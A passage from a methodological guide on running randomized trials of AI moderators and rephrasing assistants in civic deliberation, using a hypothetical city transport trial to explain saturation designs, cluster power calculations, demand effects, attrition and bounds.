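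The more accommodating assistant also made conversations more positive, which agrees with the earlier finding that AI suggestions improved their tone. Even the messages people wrote themselves were more positive than messages in sessions without AI. People may have picked up the assistant's tone. But they also chose which messages to write themselves, and they may have used the AI when they would otherwise have written something irritable. The remaining messages would then be more positive on average, even if the AI hadn't changed how anyone wrote.

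Everyone in an AI session had the assistant, so the experiment can't separate the assistant's effect on users from its effect on the people who read their messages. It does estimate the effect of giving everyone in a discussion the assistant, which the gun trial could not.

### Randomizing the share of members who get the tool

The city's moderator speaks to the whole group, so the city has to randomize whole groups. Members' influence on one another then causes no bias, because it is part of the effect the city wants to measure. With a tool that individuals use, such as a rephrasing assistant, researchers can also measure this influence separately.

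Researchers can measure how participants influence one another by using two lotteries. The first sets the share of each group's members who will get the tool, and the second selects those members. Hudgens and Halloran formalized this approach in 2008, and it is often called a randomized saturation design. The Tanzanian deliberative poll used a simple version, treating no one in half of the places and seven of ten respondents in the rest.

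Let Y(1, p) be the average outcome for people who have the tool in groups where a share p of the members have it. Y(0, p) is the average for the members of those groups who don't, and Y(0, 0) is the average in groups without the tool. Four effects follow:

- **Total effect on users:** Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0)
- **Spillover effect on non-users:** Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)
- **Direct effect:** Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)
- **Overall effect:** p × (total effect on users) + (1 − p) × (spillover effect on non-users)

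The table shows invented ratings, from 0 to 100, of how well residents felt understood in groups of six. The average rating is 60 in groups without an assistant.

| Members with the assistant | Users' average | Non-users' average | Total effect on users | Spillover on non-users | Direct effect | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 63 | 62 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 4 of 6 | 66 | 65 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5.7 |
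| 6 of 6 | 68 | – | 8 | – | – | 8.0 |

If the city gave the assistant to two members of every group and compared them with the other four, it would find a 1-point difference and might reject a tool that could raise everyone's rating by 8 points.

Health researchers already use this design. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that randomly assigned a dosage to each village, then randomly chose households within it. The researchers assumed that households could influence others in their own village but not elsewhere. A deliberation trial has to make the same assumption about groups, which is more plausible for strangers who meet once online than for neighbors who meet in the same hall.

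Baird and colleagues conclude in the 2018 journal version of their article that designs which are better at measuring spillovers are worse at detecting average effects. The standard error formulas in the working paper can be used to estimate this tradeoff for a trial of 600 residents in groups of six, assuming a modest correlation of 0.1 among members' answers. If half the groups get the assistant for everyone and half get none, the trial can reliably detect an effect as small as 0.28 standard deviations. If a third of the groups have no assistant, a third have it for three members, and a third have it for everyone, the smallest detectable effect of giving it to everyone rises to 0.34. A spillover onto non-users would have to be about 0.39 to be detected.

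The best shares of members to give the tool depend on the research question. To learn how effects change as more members get the tool, Baird and colleagues recommend two shares equally far above and below 50 percent, with half of the groups at each. In this example their formula gives about 14 and 86 percent, so the nearest options in a group of six are one member and five. But that design has no groups without the tool, so the city can't use it to decide whether to buy the tool.

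Such a trial is also harder to analyze than a simple one. A randomization test normally repeats the lottery many times on a computer and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. This requires knowing what each person would have answered under every possible draw. The hypothesis that the tool doesn't affect non-users doesn't specify how those people would have answered if they had received it. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) develops tests that restrict the comparison to draws for which the hypothesis does specify the missing answers.

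### Keeping groups apart

None of these designs prevents influence between groups, but the city can easily limit it. It can hold all the discussions at the same time, have residents complete the survey before they leave the call, and assign couples and housemates to the same arm. A score based on the transcripts would then be almost unaffected, because nobody could have heard about another group's discussion before finishing their own. A follow-up task two weeks later would be more vulnerable to this influence.

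If residents have to meet over several weeks, the city could randomize whole districts, but this would make the estimate much less precise. Suppose the 600 residents come from ten districts, with five in each arm, and that the correlation between two people's answers is 0.1 if they are in the same group and 0.02 if they are in different groups in the same district. Even the 0.02 correlation would raise the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to about 0.42 standard deviations, after allowing for the small number of districts. Randomizing districts is worth this loss of precision only if the city expects strong influence between groups.

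Researchers could also hold the moderated and unaided sessions on separate dates. If the unaided groups all met in March and the moderated groups in April, the moderator couldn't influence the unaided groups, but any news about the buses in April would affect only the moderated groups. It would be better to use many dates and randomly assign each one to a condition. Researchers would then have to analyze each date as a unit, much as they would a district.

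Researchers can also use two lotteries to test whether groups influence one another. In some districts, most groups would get the moderator, and in others only a few would. If unaided groups did better in districts with many moderated groups than in districts with few, the benefits were probably spreading to them.

### When one group tries several conditions

A group can also influence its own later results. Researchers sometimes have each group try every condition. Parisi and colleagues did this in the charity allocation trials, where agreement after discussion rose slightly from round to round. Comparing a group with itself removes stable differences between groups. If a group's scores in two rounds correlate at 0.5, this design needs only a quarter as many groups as a trial where each group tries one condition.

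The danger is carryover, where one condition still affects the group during the next. In the example below, an unaided group scores 50 in its first round. The AI moderator adds 6 points, practice adds 2 in the second round, and groups that had the moderator first keep 4 of those 6 points after it is removed.

| Order | First round | Second round | AI minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then AI | 50 | 58 | 8 |
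| AI, then unaided | 56 | 56 | 0 |

The average of the two differences is 4, although the true effect is 6. Randomizing the order cancels the practice effect, which adds 2 points to one difference and subtracts 2 from the other, but it doesn't remove the carryover. Comparing only the first rounds gives the correct answer of 6, but it uses only half of the data and loses the advantage of comparing each group with itself.

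A break between rounds helps if the effect fades, as irritation with a clumsy moderator might. It won't help if the moderator has taught a group to invite quiet members to speak, because the group may keep doing so without the moderator. The transport trial should therefore give each group one condition. If the city wants unaided groups to try the moderator, they can do so after the trial has measured its outcomes.

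### How many groups does the city need?

Even when every group has one condition and no contact with the others, influence within groups affects how large the trial must be. People who have talked together for an evening tend to give similar answers, because they have persuaded one another and because they shared the same experience. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

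Here τ² is the variance between groups and σ² is the variance within them. If ρ is 0, one member's answer doesn't help you predict the others', so six members provide six separate pieces of information. If ρ is 1, all six give the same answer and the group provides only one.

For groups of m people, the design effect shows how much larger the sample must be than a sample of unrelated individuals:

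Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of six and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. The 600 residents therefore provide as much information as 600 ÷ 1.5 = 400 independent participants, or 200 in each arm. With 300 independent participants per arm, the smallest effect that the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is 2.8 × √(2/300), or about 0.23 standard deviations. With 200 per arm, it is 0.28.

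To detect an effect of 0.1, each arm would need the equivalent of 2 × (2.8/0.1)² = 1,568 independent participants. Multiplying by two arms and by the design effect of 1.5 gives 4,704 residents, or 784 groups. The table shows how these figures change with the intraclass correlation.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample from 600 residents | Smallest detectable effect | Groups needed to detect 0.1 |
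|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 545 | 0.24 | 575 |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 400 | 0.28 | 784 |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 240 | 0.36 | 1,307 |
| 0.50 | 3.5 | 171 | 0.43 | 1,830 |

The city won't know the intraclass correlation in advance, and it will differ between outcomes. Ratings of the discussion may be very similar within a group because everyone is describing the same event, while knowledge of permit prices may vary more from person to person. A pilot with ten groups would give only a rough estimate, so the city should also plan for a value higher than that estimate.

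Adding groups works better than making them larger. With 100 groups and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000 (100 ÷ 0.1), however many people join each group. Larger groups would also give each person less time to speak, so the city would be testing a different kind of discussion.

If the analysis ignored the groups, as the test for steering in the charity trials may have done, the standard error would be about 18 percent too small. A moderator with no effect would then produce a significant result about 11 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

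The city's primary outcome is the average DQI score of each group's messages, so the analysis compares 50 group averages with 50 others. The smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2/50) = 0.56 standard deviations of these averages. Group averages vary less than individuals do, so this figure is not directly comparable with 0.28. For an outcome measured on individuals with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of averages over six people is half that of individuals, so 0.56 standard deviations of group averages equals 0.28 standard deviations of individual scores.

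In the self-reflection trial, chatting with the AI raised DQI scores by 0.31 standard deviations of group averages compared with watching the video. If the city's moderator worked equally well, a trial of 600 residents in 100 groups would have about a 34 percent chance of detecting the effect. An 80 percent chance would require about 330 groups, or nearly 2,000 residents. The city could reduce this number by adjusting for facts it knows beforehand, such as how divided each group is, if those facts predict the scores.

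### Controls who never meet

The calculation changes if the comparison group stays at home and only answers questionnaires, as the controls in the climate poll did. These people don't take part in a discussion that could make their answers more similar, so their design effect is 1 if they are otherwise unrelated.

Suppose 300 residents deliberate in 50 groups and 300 stay at home. With a design effect of 1.5, the deliberators count as 200 unrelated people, while the controls still count as 300. The smallest detectable effect is then 2.8 × √(1/200 + 1/300), or about 0.26 standard deviations. Applying the design effect to both arms would overstate this figure at 0.28, and applying it to neither would understate it at 0.23. In the analysis, researchers can treat each control as a group of one.

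The design effect can also differ between two arms that both meet. If the moderator encourages residents to agree, answers may become more similar within the moderated groups than within the unaided ones. If the intraclass correlation were 0.2 in the moderated groups and 0.1 in the unaided ones, the design effects would be 2 and 1.5, and the smallest detectable effect would rise from 0.28 to about 0.30. Baird and colleagues assume the same variances and correlations in every arm, so the city would need to adapt their standard error formulas before using them to plan either trial.

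## Do participants report what they think researchers want to hear?

Even a trial with enough groups can mislead the city if residents change their answers to suit whoever is asking. A demand effect is a change in participants' answers or behavior caused by their guesses about what the researchers hope to find. For example, a resident who thinks the city wants to show that AI makes people more respectful may report more respect than they feel.

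Influences other than demand effects can produce the same answer. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, distinguish demand effects from Hawthorne effects, where people behave differently because they know someone is observing them, and from social desirability bias, where people give the answer that makes them look good, whatever the researchers want. In the transport trial, some residents may give high ratings to thank the city for a pleasant evening. Others may enjoy the AI moderator because it is new to them. Residents may also arrive expecting an AI to be fair, or biased, and rate the discussion accordingly.

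These influences matter to the city in different ways. Politeness is probably similar in both arms, so it mostly cancels out. Novelty has a real but temporary effect. Expectations about AI would also be present at ordinary meetings, because residents would know that the moderator was an AI. A demand effect would disappear when the researchers left, unless residents thought the city itself wanted to hear that its software worked.

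### Why the hoped-for answer is easy to guess

Researchers who test deliberation aids usually hope for more openness, more respect or more moderate opinions, and most participants could guess this. The goal is often explicit in the tool itself. If a moderator spends an hour asking participants to consider other views, the participants will know what to say when they are asked in a survey whether they did.

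Many trials also ask the same opinion questions before and after the discussion, which shows participants what the researchers plan to compare. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that repeating questions does little harm and recommended doing it whenever possible. But *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of relatively practiced respondents.

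Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the treatment itself can reveal what the researchers want:

Observed effect = true effect + (demand effect in the AI arm − demand effect in the unaided arm)

If residents in both arms inflate their ratings of respect for their opponents by 3 points to please the researchers, the comparison between the arms is still correct. But if the AI moderator's appeals for respect lead its groups to inflate their ratings by 7 points instead, the trial will overstate the moderator's benefit by 4 points.

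### Telling people the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested for demand effects by telling some respondents what the researchers expected. In five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, they repeated five political science experiments and randomly varied how much they told respondents about the purpose. In one experiment, respondents chose between news items from different outlets. Some were told nothing about the purpose, some got a hint, and some read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In another version, some respondents read the opposite prediction, with a plausible reason for it.

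Mummolo and Peterson found no sign that effects were larger among respondents who knew the hypothesis, as they should have been if respondents wanted to help. They then offered some people an extra 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about using force against democracies and by about 5 points in one about welfare. It made no detectable difference among respondents from the survey company Qualtrics.

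Many respondents weren't paying attention, which weakens this evidence. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis outright raised the share who later identified it by only 14 to 19 percentage points. If the share rises by 15 points, and each person who learns the hypothesis exaggerates their response by 10 points, the average effect would rise by only 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points, which would be hard to detect. The results are good evidence that a sentence explaining the hypothesis does little to change survey responses, but weaker evidence about people who fully understand what the researchers want.

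Mummolo and Peterson also looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment without being told. In the next experiment, the effect was 6 points larger among these people than among others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if it came entirely from demand, it would inflate the average effect by only 2 or 3 points. That would rarely change the conclusion of a political science experiment, but it could matter for AI deliberation aids. The rephrasing assistant in the gun trial, for example, raised the partners' scores by only 2.5 to 4 points.

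*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with 2,254 people on Prolific. One of the experiments tried to change attitudes toward a group, which is close to what deliberation aids are meant to do. Participants who read the hypothesis believed it was the purpose of the study, but their attitudes were no different from those of participants who hadn't read it.

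### Asking for the answer

Researchers can cue participants to do more or less of something and measure how much their behavior changes, rather than only revealing a hypothesis. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or making a risky investment. In the weak cue, the researchers said they expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. In the strong cue, they told participants that doing so would be a favor to them.

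The gap between people given the "more" cue and people given the "less" cue averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak cues and 0.6 with the strong cues. In a follow-up with the strong cue, about 65 percent of people moved in the requested direction, 30 percent didn't move, and 5 percent moved in the opposite direction.

These gaps can put limits on a treatment effect. If the cues push at least as hard as any hints already in the experiment, the answer people would give without trying to please anyone lies between the two averages. Therefore:

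Lower bound = (treated people, "less" cue) − (control people, "more" cue)

Upper bound = (treated people, "more" cue) − (control people, "less" cue)

De Quidt and colleagues applied this method to a task in which people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. They estimated that paying people by results raised effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations using the weak cues, and by between 0.23 and 1.21 using the strong ones. Even the wider range is entirely above zero, so the effect of the strong cues was too small to account for the whole effect of pay.

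The city could add a weak cue to its final survey. The table shows invented ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much residents respect people who disagree with them about the bus lanes.

| | "Less" cue | No cue | "More" cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI moderator | 64 | 66 | 67 |
| Unaided | 59 | 60 | 62 |

The usual estimate is 66 − 60 = 6 points. The lower bound is 64 − 62 = 2 and the upper bound is 67 − 59 = 8, so some benefit remains even under the least favorable assumption. Strong cues might instead give 58 and 72 in the AI arm and 53 and 67 in the unaided arm. The bounds would then run from −9 to 19, and the city would learn almost nothing from them.

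The lower bound of 2 is right only if the "less" cue outweighs all the moderator's hints. One sentence in a survey may not offset an hour of appeals for respect. If it doesn't, the real lower bound is below 2. The method also requires that few people do the opposite of what the researchers ask, and that the cue doesn't change how much respect residents actually feel.

It also reduces precision. If two residents in each group of six receive each version of the survey, each bound comes from comparing 100 people with 100 others. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the smallest detectable difference rises from 0.28 to about 0.42 standard deviations, before allowing for the width of the bounds.

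### From a short survey to an hour with an AI

In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence and conclude that demand effects probably have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. However, the effects may vary widely between studies. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the expected range for a new study was −0.46 to 0.89, so cues can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

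A deliberation trial may be more vulnerable to demand effects than most online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson explain that earlier theorists attributed these effects mainly to subtle cues from researchers who dealt with participants in person, and so considered automated studies the least likely to produce them. An AI moderator is automated, but it responds to what people say and can encourage some contributions over others. Residents who have just spent an hour in a discussion are also more attentive than someone clicking through a survey. But they have a real experience to report, so they rely less on hints when choosing an answer.

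Laboratory studies, where participants meet researchers, give mixed results. *The good-subject effect* (2008) reports that participants tended to confirm a hypothesis they had heard, though this depended partly on their attitude toward the experimenter. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (2024), Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues added strong cues about what researchers wanted to four classic behavioral comparisons, in a laboratory and on two online platforms. Participants responded very little in all three settings, and the researchers found no evidence that the cues eliminated or reversed an effect.

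The best recent evidence about conversations with AI comes from research on conspiracy theories rather than civic deliberation. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version, and by 9.1 points among people told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The difference was not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. Participants in the standard version could also tell what the AI was trying to do once it started arguing, so the warning may have added little.

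A better test comes from another condition, in which the researchers instructed the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, although it still said that the theory was false. The AI's goal must have been just as clear, so people who only wanted to please would have lowered their ratings by about as much as after the standard conversation. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. This suggests that demand explains no more than about a third of the standard effect, if people were equally willing to please an AI that gave them no reasons. In a second study, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. This rules out the novelty of talking to an AI as the main cause, but not demand, because a chat about cats gives people no reason to think the researchers want them to abandon a conspiracy theory.

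### When expectations count against AI

People can also resist an AI because of what they expect from it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments that randomly assigned some people to see a general warning before an AI tried to change their views. The warning made them harder to persuade. A city that introduces its AI moderator with a long list of risks might similarly reduce the moderator's effect.

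Choice may also affect how participants rate an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The title gives the main finding. In the transport trial, residents don't choose their moderator, so those who would have preferred a person may rate an AI moderator poorly for that reason alone.

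The most direct evidence about deliberation comes from Germany, where Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults from an online panel, with quotas to match the population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in organizing a deliberation, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarizing arguments, checking facts and detecting disruption. Three of the descriptions, chosen at random, assigned the task to an AI, and the other three assigned it to human facilitators. After each description, respondents rated their interest in taking part and answered five questions about the quality of the process.

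AI lowered interest by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, and rated quality by 0.29 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky. The estimates imply that interest fell by about 0.47 points among people whose concern was one standard deviation above average, and by 0.13 points among those one standard deviation below. Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarize or organize arguments, which many developers consider its most promising use, but they rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking.

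Each respondent saw both AI and human versions, so the comparison was easy to notice, and some may have exaggerated their distrust because they thought the researchers expected it. Respondents also judged a description, and might have felt differently after a real session. But people whom their city invites will usually have only a description to judge, too.

The AI penalty is another reason to use more than one comparison. Suppose the AI moderator raises ratings of the discussion by 5 points, and knowing that an AI is present lowers them by 3. The city would find a gain of 2 points over unaided deliberation and 5 points over a placebo AI. The 2-point gain is what the city would get in practice, while the developer would learn from the 5-point gain that the moderating works and that residents' distrust offsets part of the benefit.

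### 181 people and three lost votes

One recent trial found large benefits on outcomes that participants could easily adjust to match what they thought the researchers wanted. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people accept decisions they disagree with. They recruited 181 Americans through Prolific to vote on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Every participant then saw a simulated decision that went against their vote.

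In the trial, some participants took a 45-minute voice interview with an AI about their lives and views. Some explored a visualization that placed other people on a scale of predicted support for the proposal, and could listen to clips of those people describing their experiences. Participants did both, one or neither, which made four conditions of 42 to 48 people. The table shows the visualization's effects in standard deviations, with 90 percent intervals, for people who had not taken the interview.

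| Outcome | Effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported learning about the topics | 0.93 | 0.63 to 1.23 |
| Reported understanding of the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Reported change of opinion | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.63 |
| Policy support in surveys before and after | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

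Among people who had taken the interview, the effect on trust was much smaller, at 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53), and the effect on reported learning was 0.21 (0.93 − 0.72). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing.

Demand could explain part of the result. The visualization asked participants how connected they felt to the people whose stories they had heard, and the final survey asked about connection again. Participants also reported changing their opinions more than their answers before and after showed. The interview raised reported learning by 0.47 standard deviations even though it gave people no information about the topics. The researchers think that reflecting on their own beliefs made people feel they had learned something, which is plausible, but a wish to give a helpful answer would look the same. (The interview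 comparison is also weaker for another reason. People who took the interview had agreed to come back a week later, while the researchers recruited the others separately.)

A cue as strong as the weak ones in the 11 standard tasks would account for less than a fifth of the 0.71 gain in trust, while one as strong as the strong cues in those tasks would account for most of it. Both estimates are probably too high, because they measure the difference between opposite cues rather than the effect of a cue in one direction. There is also some evidence against a general wish to please, since participants who saw the visualization weren't significantly more curious about others or more willing to talk to them, although the researchers clearly hoped for both.

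Demand effects therefore probably explain some of the gain in trust, but not all of it. A more ordinary explanation is that the comparison group learned almost nothing about how the decision was made. One participant in that group even wondered whether the other voters were real. A page with the vote count and a few written reasons might have raised trust almost as much. Showing the comparison group that page would have been a better control, because it would also have tested whether people needed the voices and avatars.

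### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is a neutral description. The city can invite residents to "a discussion of the transport plan" and say that it is comparing different formats, without saying that it hopes AI will make them more respectful. A neutral description won't hide that goal if the moderator keeps mentioning it. Mummolo and Peterson's results suggest that researchers don't need to go further and invent a false purpose.

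A placebo AI controls for novelty and for expectations about AI. Adding one as a third arm would leave 200 residents in each arm instead of 300 and raise the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to about 0.34 standard deviations. The placebo also has to be believable, because residents will expect less from it if they can see that it does nothing useful. Researchers should therefore ask both AI groups early on how much they expect the tool to help.

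A separate team can run the final survey, so that residents don't feel they are rating the people who ran the deliberation to their faces. A university survey office could send it under its own name and promise that the city and the vendor will never see individual answers. The office would need a secure way to match answers to groups, and some residents may ignore a message from an organization they don't know. Using a separate team would also do little to reduce the pressure to give the answer researchers want if the questions still made that answer obvious.

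Waiting two weeks before asking gives gratitude and excitement time to fade. Real effects may fade too, so a smaller effect after two weeks doesn't prove that the first answers were insincere. Some residents would also drop out of the study before the second survey.

Researchers can also replace ratings with choices that cost participants money. Each resident might receive $10 and decide how much to give to a group on the other side of the bus lane debate. This would cost up to $6,000 for 600 residents and would measure generosity as well as respect. Demand effects can still influence donations. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, sharing money was among the tasks where people responded most to the cues. A donation is more convincing if residents make it privately, some time after the event, and without being reminded of the discussion.

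Measuring behavior during the discussion avoids the problem of flattering survey answers. In the charity allocation trials, people described facilitated rounds as more inclusive, and only the transcripts could show that participation was no more equal. Transcript coders should not know which groups had the AI moderator, so someone has to remove its messages and any replies that mention it, such as "good point, AI". This takes time and can make the remaining conversation harder to follow. The city can check whether it worked by asking the coders to guess each group's condition. If it did, they should be right about half the time. But hiding the condition only prevents bias in the coding. Residents may still speak more politely because they know what the researchers want and that someone will read the transcript.

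### Who can be kept unaware

Residents in a deliberation trial usually know whether they have an AI moderator, because they notice whether a moderator is writing to them and the organizers usually have to tell them that it is an AI. In a drug trial, by contrast, neither patients nor their doctors need to know whether a pill is real.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) hid from participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. To do this, the researchers had human persuaders online at the same time as the AI, and disabled copying and pasting so that the humans couldn't send AI-written text. Participants still knew that someone was trying to persuade them, and they may have guessed whether it was a machine from its style or speed. A city that has to disclose whether its moderator is an AI can't use this design.

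A trial can still keep some things from residents without misleading them. If it has a placebo arm, both AI groups can receive the same notice that an AI will take part, without hearing which version the researchers expect to do better. The survey staff don't need to know who was in which arm, and the analysts can work with arms labeled only A and B until they have finished the main analysis. Residents will still know about the AI, so the final survey should also ask what they thought the study was trying to show. *The good-subject effect* warns that people may not answer such questions candidly, so wrong guesses wouldn't prove that residents hadn't told researchers what they thought they wanted to hear.

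## Who takes part, who drops out, and do results hold in ordinary use?

The example of the city's transport trial has so far assumed that everyone invited takes part and answers every survey. In practice, some residents ignore letters, forget appointments or leave the final questionnaire unfinished. Losing residents at any stage changes whom the results describe, but losses after the lottery are more serious because they can also make the two arms incomparable.

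### From 10,000 letters to 456 answers

Suppose the city invites 10,000 randomly chosen residents, 800 accept, and the city draws 600 of those 800 for the trial. It assigns them to groups in advance and later sends all 600 a quiz about the plan, whether or not they joined a discussion. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Stage | AI moderator | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a group | 300 | 300 |
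| Joined the call | 285 | 285 |
| Took part with the moderator switched on | 228 | 0 |
| Answered the final quiz | 240 | 216 |

The largest drop in participation comes at the invitation stage, when 9,200 people fail to accept. Organizers often choose participants by lottery from those who accept. For a citizens' assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, they mailed 12,750 invitations and chose 30 delegates by lottery from the people who replied, according to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step towards developing a more transparent* (2024). Such a lottery can balance age and neighborhood, but it can't include people who didn't reply.

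People who distrust AI may be especially likely to decline to take part, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that AI reduced their stated interest the most. Suppose an AI moderator raises ratings of the discussion by 5 points among residents who are comfortable with AI and lowers them by 1 point among those who distrust it. If the distrustful residents make up 40 percent of the city but only 10 percent of the volunteers, the average gain in the trial will be 4.4 points, compared with 2.6 across the whole city.

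The city could count each wary volunteer more heavily. But it would need to know how common wariness is and assume that the wary people who took part resemble those who didn't. Weighting also reduces precision, so in this example 600 weighted residents would provide only as much information as 300 unweighted ones.

The chatbot trial by Velez and colleagues shows where a sample can come to differ from the population it was drawn from. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and about one in 1,570 entered the experiment. The table gives percentages from the states' voter files.

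| | All voters | Invited | Started first survey | Randomized | Answered final survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 39.3 | 43.1 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 51.1 |
| Republicans | 31.3 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Voted in 2022 | 48.2 | 45.5 | 54.8 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Black voters (Florida only) | 12.4 | 11.0 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

Almost all of the drift in the sample happened before randomization, so it doesn't bias the comparison between the arms. But it makes the results less informative about Republicans and people who rarely vote.

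Attendance is easier to manage. If a reminder tells residents that their group will have an AI moderator, wary people may skip the call, and only the AI arm will lose them. The city should send everyone the same reminder and randomly assign groups to arms as late as possible. In the events that *Beyond Polarization* analyzes, the organizers randomly assigned people to rooms at the start of the session, within limits on room size. The city could do the same, then draw lots to decide which rooms get the AI moderator. People who didn't show up would never have been assigned to an arm, so their absence couldn't unbalance the trial.

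### When one person leaves a group of six

Late randomization doesn't help with people who leave during the discussion, and in a group their departure affects everyone else's data. Suppose one resident rates the bus lanes 3 out of 10 and the other five rate them 8, so the standard deviation of the group's ratings is about 1.9. If the resident who gave the 3 loses their connection, the standard deviation drops to 0, although nobody has changed their mind. The other five also get more time to speak and no longer have an opponent to answer, so their discussion differs from the one the city planned.

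Many groups will lose at least one member even if few people leave overall. About 90 percent of the people recruited for each discussion in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) completed it, and they were paid $12 to $15 an hour. If each member of a group of six independently has a 90 percent chance of staying, about 53 percent of groups (0.9<sup>6</sup>) will finish with all six.

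Deleting the incomplete groups can bias the result even when groups were assigned at random. Suppose each arm has 25 calm groups, which score 60 for discussion quality, and 25 tense groups, which score 40. The moderator doesn't affect the scores, but it persuades some people to stay.

| | AI moderator | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Complete calm groups | 25 | 25 |
| Complete tense groups | 20 | 10 |
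| Average of complete groups | 51.1 | 54.3 |
| Average of all groups | 50.0 | 50.0 |

After the deletion, the moderator appears to lower quality by 3.2 points only because it kept ten tense groups together. (The gun trial had a similar problem with conversations that ended early.) The city should therefore choose an outcome that can be measured for every group, such as the quality of whatever the remaining members wrote, and report departures in each arm as a separate result. It could also invite a few spare residents to each session to replace people who don't appear, as long as it fills the places before the lottery.

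### The effect on people who use the tool

In the 600-resident example, 228 of the 300 people in the AI arm (76 percent) took part with the moderator on. The rest never joined or were in groups that muted the moderator. Suppose for now that everyone takes the final quiz and the AI arm scores 3.8 points higher, a difference called the assignment effect.

A developer may also want to know the effect on compliers, meaning people who use the tool if the lottery gives it to them and not otherwise:

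Effect on compliers = assignment effect / (share using the tool in the AI arm − share using it in the unaided arm)

Nobody in the unaided arm had the moderator, so the estimate is 3.8 / 0.76 = 5 points. If a tenth of the unaided residents had found a way to use it, the city would divide by 0.66 (0.76 − 0.10) instead. The calculation doesn't require identifying the compliers in the unaided arm, which would be impossible. Dividing enlarges the standard error along with the estimate, so it doesn't make a weak result stronger.

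This estimate relies on the same two assumptions as the earlier one for uncivil messages. One of them, that assignment affects scores only through use of the moderator, is doubtful here. If arguing about whether to mute the moderator distracted the 57 people in those groups and lowered their scores by 2 points each, the true effect on compliers would be 5.5 points, because the 3.8 would already include that loss.

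### Bounds when one arm loses more people

In the AI arm, 80 percent of people took the quiz, compared with 72 percent in the unaided arm. Perhaps the moderator drew in some bored residents who would otherwise have ignored the city's email. The 240 people who answered in the AI arm scored 62 on average and the 216 in the unaided arm scored 58.2, but this 3.8-point difference is between different kinds of people.

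Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, showed how far such a difference could be wrong. The method assumes that the moderator affects answering in only one direction, so that everyone who would answer without it would also answer with it. The AI arm then contains the same kinds of people as the unaided arm, plus some extra people who answered only because of the moderator. Their share is

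(0.80 − 0.72) / 0.80 = 10 percent

or 24 of the 240. Nobody knows which 24 they are, so the method considers the two most extreme possibilities.

| Who the 24 extra people might be | Average of the other 216 | Difference from 58.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 highest scorers, averaging 89 | 59.0 | 0.8 |
| The 24 lowest scorers, averaging 35 | 65.0 | 6.8 |

The moderator's effect on people who would answer whichever arm they were in is therefore between 0.8 and 6.8 points, before allowing for sampling error. Without the assumption about direction, the city could fill in every missing score with 0 or 100, but this would show only that the effect on all 600 residents is between −20 and 28 points.

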